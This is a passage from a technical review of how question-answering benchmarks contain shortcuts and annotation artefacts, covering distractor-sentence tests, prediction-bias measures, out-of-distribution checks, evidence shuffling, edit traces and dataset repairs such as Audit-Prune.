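The best evidence for this view is *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* by Liu, Lee and colleagues. They trained and tested 20 modelling approaches from 2016 to 2020 on each of 32 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of approaches that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. SQuAD's τ was 0.94 with QAMR, 0.92 with HotpotQA, 0.87 with NewsQA, 0.84 with Natural Questions and 0.77 with DROP. Twenty approaches form 190 pairs, so a τ of 0.92 means that SQuAD and HotpotQA rank about 182 of them in the same order.

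These benchmarks rank approaches similarly, even though their questions were collected in different ways. If artefacts drove the rankings, that difference should matter. SQuAD's workers wrote their questions with the passage in view, while the people who typed the Natural Questions queries into Google had not seen it. Progress on SQuAD evidently involved more than exploiting its annotators' habits. But the bAbI tasks ranked the approaches quite differently, because most approaches were either nearly perfect or close to chance on them.

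But two benchmarks can also agree because they share a shortcut. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark in which each passage is 150 random words, and each question consists of the words around the answer, with some swapped for related words, moved or dropped. It tests only approximate word matching, yet it ranked models without pretraining much as SQuAD did. A sensible-looking ranking of those older models is therefore no evidence that a benchmark measures reading. The agreement disappeared for pretrained models, so for them SQuAD must measure something more than this kind of matching.

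A benchmark can also rank systems correctly but overstate how much they have improved. XLNet beat the simpler HotpotQA reader both on the benchmark and in Trivedi and colleagues' test, but most of its 14-point lead did not reflect progress in combining facts. Ranking failed in the case that matters most, because Min and colleagues' single-paragraph reader came within three points of the best system on a benchmark for a skill it could not have.

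Trying to clean a benchmark can also change how it ranks models. ReCoRD excludes every example that one strong QA model of the time had answered correctly. Liu and colleagues found that ReCoRD and SQuAD ranked approaches similarly if they were stronger than that model, but not if they were weaker.

Their comparison retrained every approach on every benchmark, so it did not test whether a system trained on one benchmark keeps its score on another. Sen and Saffari's SQuAD-trained reader did not, scoring 75.6 on SQuAD and 41.1 on NewsQA. The retraining comparison also left out prompted language models, which now compete with fine-tuned ones on the same benchmarks. An artefact that a model can learn only through training would raise fine-tuned scores but not prompted ones. This may partly explain why a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B outscored Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on SQuAD 2.0.

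## Checks that delete nothing

An evidence ablation can show that a benchmark contains a shortcut, but not that a model uses the shortcut when given the whole text. Researchers have four main ways to look for shortcuts without deleting anything. They can add a misleading cue, compare questions where a cue works with questions where it fails, test the model on another dataset, or pair each question with another question's evidence.

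### Distractor sentences

If a model finds answers by matching words, a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it should mislead the model. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested this on SQuAD with a method called AddSent:

1. A program changes the question by swapping nouns and adjectives for antonyms, and names and numbers for similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
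2. It takes a false answer of the right type from a fixed list, in this case "Central Park".
3. It combines the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Crowdworkers correct the grammar and reject any sentence that contradicts the real answer.

AddSent added a new sentence to the end of the paragraph and changed nothing else. Each question had up to five candidate sentences, and AddSent used the one that lowered a given model's score the most. On 1,000 questions, the average F1 of 16 published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4, or to 46.6 when the sentence was picked at random.

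In the four models that Jia and Liang studied closely, 96.6% of the new errors were spans from the added sentence. This is direct evidence, which an ablation cannot provide, that models given the full passage followed the cue instead of the supporting text. Word matching may also account for some of the answers that stayed right. For one model, 41.5% of the questions it still got right shared a run of four words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. But word matching doesn't explain all the errors, because the four models' average score still fell from 75.7 to 46.1 when a search program added ten common words, chosen to lower scores and not for their link to the question.

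The same design would work for leftover annotation marks. In the lighthouse passage, a researcher could move the marks from 1902, when the board replaced the lamp, to 1894, the year of the storms. A reader that switches its answer to 1894 is following the marks.

The models' 39-point drop does not measure how much the benchmark had inflated their scores, though, because ordinary SQuAD passages seldom contain a sentence written to mislead. Human F1 also fell on AddSent, from 92.6 to 79.5, although only 27.3% of people's new errors came from the added sentence. Much of the rest was probably ordinary slips, which are more likely to appear when the score is the worst of up to five attempts. When the added sentence was chosen at random, human F1 was 89.2.

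Models can also learn to pass the test without reading any better. When Jia and Liang added uncorrected AddSent examples to the training data of a BiDAF reader, its F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they moved the distractor to the start of the paragraph and changed the list of false answers, the retrained reader scored only 39.2, against 34.3 for one without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual false answers. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) likewise attributes the problem to superficial clues that let models recognise a distractor. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026) reports that an ELECTRA reader reached 89.9 exact match on AddSent after targeted training, close to its 90.7 on SQuAD, but a model that had only learned to spot AddSent's sentences could score just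 as well.

### ShortcutQA and later models

Levy, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2023), in *Guiding LLM to Fool Itself*, used GPT-4 to edit passages from SQuAD and NewsQA, with instructions based on cues known from earlier research. GPT-4 wrote a distractor sentence, sometimes extended it, and tried it at the start and the end of the passage. It also put more words between the answer and the nearest word from the question, and reworded the text around the answer to share fewer words with the question. At most steps it produced several versions, and the researchers kept the one that most misled GPT-3.5.

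An edit counts as misleading a model only if the model answered the original correctly, the edit leaves the right answer unchanged, and the model now answers wrongly. The team checked the edits by hand and discarded those that had changed the right answer, leaving 490 of 600 questions, which they called ShortcutQA. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model | SQuAD, original | SQuAD, edited | NewsQA, original | NewsQA, edited |
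|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.4 | 69.8 | 65.6 | 54.4 |
| PaLM 2 | 91.5 | 76.7 | 56.8 | 50.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.5 | 44.0 | 47.0 | 22.0 |

GPT-3.5 lost the most, as expected, since the edits were chosen to fool it. More surprisingly, GPT-4 lost 17.6 points on SQuAD and 11.2 on NewsQA on edits it had written itself. Levy and colleagues summarise this as a 15% drop.

Only part of that drop comes from the cues. In a control experiment, GPT-4 extended the SQuAD passages and rephrased the answer sentences without instructions about shortcuts, and its F1 fell from 87.4 to 79.2. Editing alone therefore accounts for 8.2 of the 17.6 points. The other 9.4 points combine the effects of the cues and of choosing the most misleading versions, which the experiment doesn't separate.

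Later in 2023 the team repeated the procedure with a newer version of GPT-4 as both editor and reader. Its score fell by 18.8 points on SQuAD and 13.3 on NewsQA. Levy and colleagues conclude that the weakness is unlikely to shrink as models improve, but two versions of one model released months apart are weak evidence for that. No one seems to have published a rerun on later models, so the evidence about them comes from other tests with distractors.

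That evidence is mixed. *Breaking Focus* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that fixed distractors often lower the accuracy of advanced models such as GPT-4o by less than 5%, while its own search method lowered accuracy by about 45% on average. In that method, one model adds irrelevant material to a multiple-choice question, guided by the wrong options, and a program keeps revising the most promising versions until the model under test fails every time. The search also skips questions that look hard to spoil, so the 45% depends on the choice of questions and the search effort as well as on the models.

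*The Distracting Effect* (2025) suggests that larger models generally handle irrelevant passages better. In *Sieve and Sage* (2026), accuracy on the medical benchmark MedQA fell from 35.1% to 22.8% when the researchers added conflicting passages, and to 24.6% with adversarial ones. All three percentages match whole numbers of correct answers out of 57, so the sample may have been very small. In a long input full of distractors, there is a greater risk that one of them contains the right answer, so *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) used GPT-4o mini to screen out hard distractors that gave the answer in any form.

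Edits that weren't designed to mislead models are a useful comparison. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Beyond Static Synthetic Noise*, replaced SQuAD passages with later versions from Wikipedia's edit history. Sixteen fine-tuned models lost at most about 1.5% of their F1 overall. The team then collected questions on which the edits had made such models fail, and GPT-4o lost 7.8% and 6.2% of its accuracy on the two resulting sets. These edits show that a model is fragile but not what it was relying on, because they don't target a particular cue.

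### Prediction bias

Researchers can also leave the passages alone and sort the questions. If a model relies on a cue, it should do better on questions where the cue leads to the answer than on the rest. Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2024), in *Think Twice*, call this difference prediction bias and measure it as follows:

1. Give each question a number for the suspected cue, such as how many words separate the answer from the nearest question word.
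2. Split the questions at a threshold. For word distance, the best threshold was seven words.
3. Draw 800 questions at random from each subset, score the model by exact match, and repeat this 100 times.
4. For each subset, find the interval that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

If the intervals run from L₁ to U₁ and from L₂ to U₂, then

prediction bias = max(0, L₁ − U₂, L₂ − U₁).

Prediction bias is the gap between the two subsets' confidence intervals, or zero if they overlap, which makes it a deliberately conservative measure. Suppose a model gets 85% right on one subset and 75% on the other. With samples of 800, the intervals would be about 82.5 to 87.5 and 72 to 78, so the prediction bias would be 4.5 points, not 10. A bias of zero therefore can't rule out a real difference of a few points.

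Mikula and colleagues tested seven features of SQuAD questions, including word distance, answer position and answer length. They also scored SQuAD's human annotators against one another to see how much of each score gap reflects difficulty. The table gives prediction bias in points.

| Reader | Word distance | Answer length | Average of seven features |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 8.6 | 12.5 | 4.0 |
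| RoBERTa-Large | 4.8 | 10.9 | 2.8 |
| T0, prompted | 3.2 | 16.7 | 5.1 |
| Flan-T5-Large, prompted | 1.9 | 13.6 | 2.3 |
| People | 0.3 | 13.6 | 2.2 |

People show the same answer-length gap as the models, probably because annotators find it harder to agree on the boundaries of a long answer. Without the human row, that gap would make answer length look like the worst shortcut in the dataset. Word distance hardly affects people, so BERT's 8.6-point gap there is much better evidence of a shortcut. Excluding answer length lowers BERT's average gap from 4.0 to 2.6 points and people's from 2.2 to 0.3, which widens the contrast between them.

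This method has the advantage over ablation of leaving the text unchanged. It also works for features that can't simply be deleted, such as the distance between two words. Its main weakness is that the two subsets contain different questions, which is also why comparing marked and unmarked passages is unreliable. Human performance is an imperfect control for this, since a question can be hard for a small model and easy for a person even if no shortcut is involved. Many datasets also lack several independent human answers per question.

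A model's prediction bias can also fall because the model gets worse. The training method LearnedMixin cut BERT's bias on answer length from 12.5 to 0.9 but raised the score on the harder subset only from 69.0 to 70.4, so most of the reduction must have come from more mistakes on the easier subset. Mikula and colleagues therefore report the score on the harder subset alongside the bias.

### Testing on another dataset

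To split a test set or add a distractor, researchers must already suspect a particular cue. A simpler approach is out-of-distribution testing, which means testing a model on a different dataset from the one it was trained on. A shortcut that works only on the original dataset will fail on the new one, even if nobody has identified it.

Two datasets can share a cue. Suppose two teams use the same annotation tool, and it leaves brackets around the answers in both datasets. A reader that learned to copy bracketed text from one would also do well on the other, and its score would look like evidence of general reading ability. This can happen even if the teams use different tools. If annotators for both datasets tend to pick answers near words that also appear in the question, a reader that learns this pattern from one dataset can use it on the other.

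Mikula and colleagues tried to train shortcuts out of BERT. One method, aimed at word distance, raised the model's average F1 on three other datasets by 2.8 points, but its prediction bias for word distance also rose by 1.1 points. The higher F1 therefore can't have come from weaker reliance on that cue.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, tested the assumption that out-of-distribution scores reveal reliance on shortcuts. They took ten question-answering models trained only on SQuAD, including five of the most downloaded on Hugging Face, and ranked them by exact match on each of five other datasets. They also ranked the models by reliance on five shortcuts, measured as the relative fall in accuracy on SQuAD questions where the shortcut doesn't work. If the assumption holds, the rankings should agree.

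The middle column of the table gives their agreement as Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The last column comes from another experiment, in which the team trained RoBERTa-Large on each dataset in turn and measured how much it relied on the same shortcuts in SQuAD.

| Dataset | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) | Fall in accuracy after training on the dataset |
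|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 or 0.87 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 or 0.78 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD itself | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

The paper gives two values for TriviaQA and AdversarialQA. Ten readers form 45 pairs, so a τ of 0.75 means that the two rankings order about 39 pairs the same way. For Natural Questions the figure is about 25, barely more than the 22.5 expected by chance. With so few readers, unrelated rankings would often produce a τ of 0.25, and the differences among the top four datasets mean little. The broad contrast is still striking, because results on two datasets that researchers have used to test generalisation revealed almost nothing about these shortcuts, and less than results on SQuAD's own validation set. Even the high values might partly reflect general quality, since a better reader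 tends to do well on everything.

The choice of dataset can change which reader looks best. T5-Large came first on both NewsQA and Natural Questions, but its accuracy fell by an average of 4.65% without the shortcuts, compared with 3.61% for an ELECTRA model, the reader that relied on them least. Most of this difference comes from answer length, and people show a similar gap on that feature. Excluding answer length, the averages would be 2.06% and 1.76%, so T5-Large may not be a much worse choice.

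The last column of the table is the main evidence for shared shortcuts. Readers trained on the other datasets still did worse on SQuAD questions where the shortcuts fail, and Štefánik and colleagues conclude that the datasets contain the same kinds of cue. The very large figure for TriviaQA probably overstates how much it shares with SQuAD. In a similar test by Mikula and colleagues, a reader trained on TriviaQA had a prediction bias of 43.2 points for answer length and no more than 5.2 for any other feature. That reader may have learned to give short answers, which would reflect a difference in annotation style rather than a shared shortcut.

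A good training set is also not necessarily a good test set. TriviaQA gave the best indication of which SQuAD readers relied on shortcuts, yet training on it produced one of the most reliant readers. Štefánik and colleagues suggest that the format of the data may explain this. SearchQA has delimiters between sections of its text, and Natural Questions has references within its text, so a score on such a dataset may mostly reflect how well a reader handles the unfamiliar marks. They did not test this, but it would be easy to test by removing the marks and ranking the readers again.

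### Swapping evidence between questions

Shuffling gives each question a real piece of evidence that belongs to another question, so no part of the input is missing. Shao (2026), in *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, combines shuffling with a test of how well one can guess the labels from metadata, meaning properties such as the type of question or the form of the answer. The two measures are:

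- MPDS (Metadata Prior Dominance Score) = A_meta / A_full
- ΔEvi = A_full − A_shuffled

A_full is the system's normal accuracy, A_shuffled is its accuracy with shuffled evidence, and A_meta is the accuracy of a program that uses only the metadata and picks the most common label for each combination. A high MPDS means the metadata-only program comes close to the system's normal accuracy. A ΔEvi near zero means the system does about as well with the wrong evidence.

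Shao argues that researchers need both checks, and built a synthetic version of HotpotQA to show why. Its MPDS is 0.643, so metadata alone yields less than two-thirds of the system's accuracy. Always giving the most common label would do almost as well as using the metadata, and after a correction for this, the score is only 0.03. ΔEvi is zero, which means that the system was just as accurate with evidence from other questions. It must have been getting its answers from the questions themselves, since they were the only part of the input that still matched the labels. Someone who checked only the metadata might have assumed that the system needed the evidence.

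The example shows that a metadata check can miss a serious flaw, but not that this happens in practice. Shao designed the dataset to have the flaw and found no natural benchmark with the same combination of scores. A HotpotQA set rebuilt from real data also had a ΔEvi near zero, but 578 of its 600 test items had the same label. A question-only model scored 97.5% on it, so adding the evidence could improve the score only slightly.

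A ΔEvi of zero can also mean that the system is too weak to use the evidence. On the sentence-pair benchmark SNLI, a simple classifier based on word frequencies had a ΔEvi of −0.01, while BERT's was 0.37. Shao therefore recommends repeating any near-zero result with stronger models.

A large ΔEvi does not prove careful reading either. On the fact-checking benchmark FEVER, four neural models had values of 0.63 to 0.68. But when the evidence was shuffled, one model abstained on at least 1,980 of 2,000 claims, which it could have done just by detecting that the claim and the evidence were about different things.

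This limitation is more serious for extractive question answering than for the classification tasks in the audit. If a researcher swaps the passages in SQuAD, the gold span will usually be missing from the new passage, so every span reader will fail. Even a reader that only copies the text between leftover brackets would have a very high ΔEvi and appear to depend heavily on the evidence. Swapping the questions instead, as Kaushik and Lipton did in their passage-only test, avoids this problem because the original answer is still in the passage. The bracket-copying reader would then keep its score, exposing the shortcut.

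## How removing a cue can create a new one

Deleting a cue changes the text in ways a model may be able to detect. Suppose an annotation tool puts spaces inside its marks, so that the lighthouse passage reads "in `$! 1902 !$`." A program that deletes only the symbols leaves two spaces before the date and a stray one after it. Most people would overlook these spaces, but a fine-tuned model whose tokenizer keeps them could learn to copy whatever lies between them, so the cleaned benchmark would have the same fault.

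An edit trace is a detectable sign that someone has altered a text. It can raise a model's score by pointing to the answer, or lower the score by making the text look unfamiliar. A change in score after an ablation may therefore be due to the edit rather than the loss of the cue.

Most of the evidence on edit traces comes from a related task, in which a system judges whether a set of passages contains enough information to answer a question. To test this, researchers need sets that lack the information, and they usually make them by altering sets that have it.

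### Traces left by removing evidence

*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) uses the example question "When was Parasite's director born?" One passage names Bong Joon-ho as the film's director, and another gives his year of birth. The table shows how each way of making this evidence insufficient could introduce a cue that reveals the change.

| Method | What the system receives | Possible giveaway |
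|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The question and only the passage about who directed the film | One passage instead of two |
| Substitution | The question, with a passage about an award in place of the one about the birth | Patterns in the passages |
| Question swap | Both passages, with a question about where the director was born | The wording of the question |

A crude rule can be scored by how often it ranks the sufficient version of a pair above the insufficient one, where 0.5 is chance. On IIRC, a benchmark whose evidence sets differ in size, counting the passages scored 0.891. In a version of HotpotQA that creates the insufficient set by replacing a passage, both sets are the same size, so counting scored exactly 0.500. But the substitute passage usually shared fewer words with the question, and a rule based on that difference scored 0.941. Adding the same 20 passages to both sets masked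 the difference and lowered that rule's score to 0.510, but a classifier that read only the passages still scored 0.743.

In SQuAD 2.0, too, removing one cue left another. Counting the words that a question shares with the passage scored 0.993 at identifying unanswerable questions when those questions were about something else, but only 0.573 when annotators had written them about the passage. A classifier that read only the questions still scored 0.607 on the annotator-written set.

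### ChainCheck

*ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) added a control to this kind of test, an edit that leaves enough evidence to answer the question. Suppose the question is "When was the designer of the Carrow Point lighthouse born?" A reader has to find the designer's name in one passage and the birth date in another.

| Version | First passage | Second passage | Is the answer there? |
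|---|---|---|---|
| A: original | Ada Marsh designed the lighthouse. | Ada Marsh was born in 1832. | Yes |
| B: consistent swap | Ruth Hale designed the lighthouse. | Ruth Hale was born in 1832. | Yes |
| D: broken swap | Ada Marsh designed the lighthouse. | Ruth Hale was born in 1832. | No |

The letter C stands for a broken chain with no edit, which nobody can make from an intact one. A system gives each version a score for how sufficient the evidence is. AUC(X > Y) is the share of questions for which version X gets a higher score than version Y, with ties counting half. Han and colleagues then calculate:

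- ordinary score = AUC(A > D)
- chain effect = AUC(B > D) − 0.5
- edit effect = AUC(A > B) − 0.5
- selectivity = chain effect − |edit effect|

A system that only followed the chain would rate A and B equally and put both above D. A system that only detected whether a text had any edits would rate B and D equally and put A above both. The ordinary score can't distinguish the two systems because it would be 1 for both, but selectivity would be 0.5 for the first and −0.5 for the second.

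Han and colleagues swapped names instead of deleting passages because deletions were too easy to detect. Using questions from MuSiQue, they trained a classifier to tell original sets of passages from altered ones by surface features such as length and word overlap. It scored 0.959 when all the supporting passages were missing and 0.922 when one was missing, but only 0.568 when a name had been swapped.

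That low figure was falsely reassuring. On 2,214 HotpotQA questions, another scorer used a language model to measure the probability of each passage's text separately. It could not detect whether the names matched, yet it reached an ordinary score of 0.997. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the datasets differ, but the gap probably exists because swapping a name hardly affects length or word overlap, while a language model assigns the name a low probability in its new context.

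### What the systems responded to

The main comparison covered eight systems built on one language model, Qwen3.8-27B. Seven were trained on pairs of originals and broken swaps. The eighth was the model itself, prompted to judge whether the evidence was sufficient. The table gives the selectivity of four of the eight systems.

| System | MuSiQue (122 questions) | 2WikiMultiHopQA (295) | HotpotQA (2,276) |
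|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on one layer of the model | −0.656 | −0.078 | −0.240 |
| Classifier that compares passages | −0.410 | +0.078 | −0.071 |
| Fine-tuned judge | −0.147 | +0.020 | −0.018 |
| Prompted judge | +0.139 | +0.163 | +0.018 |

All four had ordinary scores above 0.9 on every dataset. The trained systems understandably responded strongly to edits. Every edited text in their training data was an example of insufficient evidence, so training did not teach them to tell an edit from a broken chain.

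Before scoring the MuSiQue questions in the table, Han and colleagues predicted that six of the trained systems would all have a large edit effect and negative selectivity, and that the prompted judge would have positive selectivity. Both predictions held on MuSiQue. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, five of the six trained systems had positive selectivity instead. Neither prediction held on HotpotQA, where one trained system's selectivity was not clearly negative and the confidence interval for the judge's selectivity, −0.007 to 0.042, included zero.

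The HotpotQA result deserves the most weight because no two of its questions shared a document. In the 2WikiMultiHopQA set, about three-quarters of the records belonged to one group linked by shared documents, so the set provided far fewer independent tests than it had records.

Part of the failure on HotpotQA may come from the design of the test. The consistent swap changes two passages and the broken swap only one, so a system that lowers its score for every edit will penalize the consistent swap more. To correct this, Han and colleagues made a broken version with two edits. In the lighthouse example, it would say that Clara Finch designed the lighthouse and that Ruth Hale was born in 1832. On HotpotQA, the judge's selectivity rose from 0.018 to 0.171, and that of the single-layer classifier from −0.240 to −0.019. On MuSiQue, the classifier's chain effect went from −0.205 to +0.180, so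 the sign of a result can depend on how researchers make the altered versions. The reversal doesn't prove that the unequal number of edits was the cause, because the second edit may also have made the text less coherent or natural.

A real replacement name can also contradict what a model already knows, for example if a passage credits *Parasite* to another director. In an exploratory run on MuSiQue, the prompted judge had an edit effect of 0.102 with real names and 0.000 with fictional ones. The two runs did not use exactly the same questions, so the names may not explain the whole difference.

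Even a well-matched edit doesn't show that a system reasons. In a further test on HotpotQA, Han and colleagues used two replacement names in all four combinations, so that each edited passage appeared equally often in intact and broken chains. The maximum score on this test is 0.5, and any scorer that adds up separate scores for the passages gets exactly 0. Eleven systems scored between 0.308 and 0.484, but a program that only checked whether the name in the first passage matched the title of the second scored 0.5. All 11 systems also responded to an additional edit when the chain was already broken.

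The MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA records are public, along with a program that calculates the measures. Outsiders can use these records to repeat the comparison of edits and broken chains with another model. They cannot exactly reproduce the 0.997 or the failed replication, or confirm that the predictions came first, because the HotpotQA records, the trained systems, the code that validated the swaps and the dated record of the predictions are private.

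### When the edit changes the scoring

An edit can also affect whoever judges the answers. Yang (2026) found this in *Structure-Aware Semantic Chunking with Title-Chain Prefixes*, a study of a retrieval system, which searches a collection for pieces of text relevant to a query. Each piece began with a chain of titles naming its document and headings. Yang removed these prefixes to measure how much they helped.

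The top result changed for 86.9% of 1,600 queries. To find out whether the new results were worse, Yang had two DeepSeek models rate each result's relevance from 0 to 3. The models agreed moderately with the prefixes (kappa 0.45) but almost no better than chance without them (kappa 0.04), although the queries and instructions were the same. Without a title, a line such as "Set the limit to 50" could come from almost any manual, and Yang concludes that the models needed the titles to tell what a piece of text was about.

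If the annotators no longer agree on what is relevant, a difference between the two versions of the system is weak evidence about retrieval. Yang therefore recommends judging both versions against something the edit can't affect, such as human labels or a fixed answer key.

This is a small study of one private collection, and both annotators came from the same company. The kappa also counts a disagreement between ratings of 2 and 3 as heavily as one between 0 and 3, though Yang considers the fall too large for this to change the conclusion. The paper also withdraws some ablation scores from an earlier draft because no files supported them. The 0.04 is best treated as a reason to recheck agreement after an edit, not as an estimate of how far agreement usually falls.

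The gold spans in a span benchmark are a fixed answer key, as long as the edit doesn't change the answer's wording. But exact match rejects too many good answers, so researchers sometimes use a language model as the judge instead. If the judge's input includes the passage, editing the passage might make the judge stricter or more lenient. Giving it only the question, the gold answer and the prediction would avoid this.

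### Edits as repairs

The risk of creating a new cue is greater when researchers repair a dataset, because later models will train on the edited version and can learn the traces the edits leave. SQuAD 2.0 is a mild example, since its unanswerable questions fixed one weakness but introduced the negation cue that Sen and Saffari found.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, studied a repair in which people edit an example slightly so that its correct label changes. Comparing the two versions is supposed to teach a model which words matter. In one pair of sentences about two children eating a pizza, an editor changes "eating" to "drinking" so that the second sentence contradicts the first. A model trained on many such edits may learn to compare the verbs and overlook a change from "two children" to "three children".

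The edits also strengthened an existing cue. A negation in the second sentence usually went with the label "contradiction" in the original sentence pairs, and did so even more often in the edited data. On a test designed to counter this cue, models trained on the edited data scored 49.6%, compared with 57.5% for models trained on the same amount of original data. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out that forbidding negation might not help, since annotators could find another shortcut.

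### Audit-Prune

Removing whole items avoids edit traces, because the remaining text is unchanged. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) did this in *Judging by the Cover* for TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. TruthfulQA's makers had already revised it once, because models could do well on the original multiple-choice version by picking the odd one out. The revised version pairs one true answer with one false answer for each of 790 questions.

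The new version also had a cue. Namjoo and colleagues described each answer by six features: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, how many words it has, how long those words are on average, and how varied they are. A simple classifier given only these features, without the question, distinguished true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, with an AUC of 0.715 (chance is 0.5). Negation contributed the most.

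Their procedure, Audit-Prune, removes the pairs that most reveal the label. It gives pair i the score

bᵢ = Σₖ |βₖ| × |Δᵢₖ| × 1[Δᵢₖ and Δ̄ₖ have the same sign],

where βₖ is the weight that the classifier gives to feature k, Δᵢₖ is the difference in that feature between the true and false answers of the pair, and Δ̄ₖ is the average difference over the dataset. If true answers generally contain more negations, a pair with a negation only in its true answer gets a high score. A pair with a negation only in its false answer gets nothing for that feature, and keeping it helps to balance the dataset. The procedure then runs as follows:

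1. Remove the pair with the highest score.
2. Retrain the classifier on the remaining pairs and recalculate the scores.
3. Repeat until the classifier's AUC is no higher than a chosen limit, here 0.53.
4. Put back any removed pair whose return keeps the AUC within the limit.

This kept 476 of the 790 pairs, with an AUC of 0.528. Recalculating the scores at each step was essential, because ranking the pairs once and removing them in that order never brought the AUC below 0.583. AFLite, an older method that removes the examples a classifier on neural features classifies most easily, left an AUC of 0.603 with the same number of pairs.

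The procedure removes pairs until the AUC reaches a set level, so the final AUC is not independent evidence of success. A better test used 131 new questions whose false answers had the surface features typical of true ones. Of nine classifiers built on language models, five did significantly better on these questions after training on the pruned set than after training on the full set. One based on Llama 3.2 3B improved from 26.7% to 45.0%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

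Pruning also changes the benchmark's content. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the negation was legitimate, because the right response to a misconception is often "No". Across 14 models, scores on the pruned and full sets had a rank correlation of 0.915, slightly below the average of 0.961 for random subsets of the same size. A low AUC rules out only cues that these six features can capture.

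The method does not apply directly to span selection, where the answer is a stretch of the passage and has no matching false answer. A version for spans would need features such as position and markup, and would have to compare the sentence containing the gold span with the passage's other sentences.

### Repairs that bring new flaws

In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) checked whether earlier repairs of multiple-choice benchmarks had worked. Their tool uses language models to look for questions that appear online, shortcuts in the answer options, and breaches of 19 rules educators follow when writing questions.

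The repairs mostly achieved their specific aims but worsened other flaws. MMLU-Pro made the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU harder by adding wrong options written by a language model, and average accuracy fell from 79% to 63%. But the share of questions with implausible wrong options rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with a "wrong" option that was correct rose from 10% to 22%. For example, one question asks how much an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The answer is "zero", but "does not change" is listed as a wrong option. Some of the fall in accuracy may therefore come from bad questions, so a lower score after a repair is not proof of a better benchmark.

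GoldenSwag, a repaired version of the commonsense benchmark HellaSwag, reduced the share of questions with several correct answers from 18% to 4%, but the share with grammatical mismatches between question and options rose from 68% to 79%. Automated filtering may have caused this rise without adding any new mistakes, if it removed questions without mismatches more often than questions with them.

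Balepur and colleagues also gave three language models a list of errors to fix and had them rewrite TruthfulQA questions. The share of questions with at least two errors fell from 97% to 64–68%, but 56–68% of the rewritten questions had an error that the original did not. These figures are rough because even the best model they tested agreed only moderately with people about writing errors (kappa 0.53). The findings also concern answer options, which span benchmarks don't have. The most similar risk in a span benchmark is that an edit makes a second span correct or leaves the gold span incomplete.

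### What to report after repairing a span benchmark

Readers of a report on a repaired span benchmark need to be able to separate the effect of the cue from the effect of the repair. The report should include:

- **Both scores.** Researchers should score the same models on the old and new versions, and give results separately for the questions they changed. A prompted model's score on the unchanged questions should stay the same. If it moves, something in the scoring has changed. When Han and colleagues regrouped the inputs to one judge into different batches, 17 of 2,214 comparisons came out differently, although the text was identical.
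- **The number of items changed.** The report should count edited and deleted questions separately and say how the researchers made each edit, much as Qiu and colleagues do for insufficient evidence.
- **A control edit.** This is a change of the same size that leaves the cue in place, like the deletion of neutral text described earlier. Suppose accuracy on 300 marked questions falls from 95% to 60% when the marks go, and to 93% after the control edit. Disturbance to the text then explains about 2 of the 35 points.
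- **A test for edit traces.** The researchers should train a classifier to tell edited passages from untouched ones without the question, and test it on passages from other documents. Length and word overlap are not enough, as ChainCheck's 0.568 and 0.997 suggest, so the test should also include a language model's probabilities.

In a span benchmark, a trace does the most harm when it shows where the answer is. If a program can guess which sentence contains an edit, the researchers should also count how often that sentence contains the gold span. In the example with the stray spaces, the edited sentence would always contain it. Removing extra spaces from every passage, including those that never had marks, would fix that trace.

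If the benchmark's makers still have the passages from before annotation, they can avoid most of this work by restoring the original text, which removes the marks and leaves no edit to detect.
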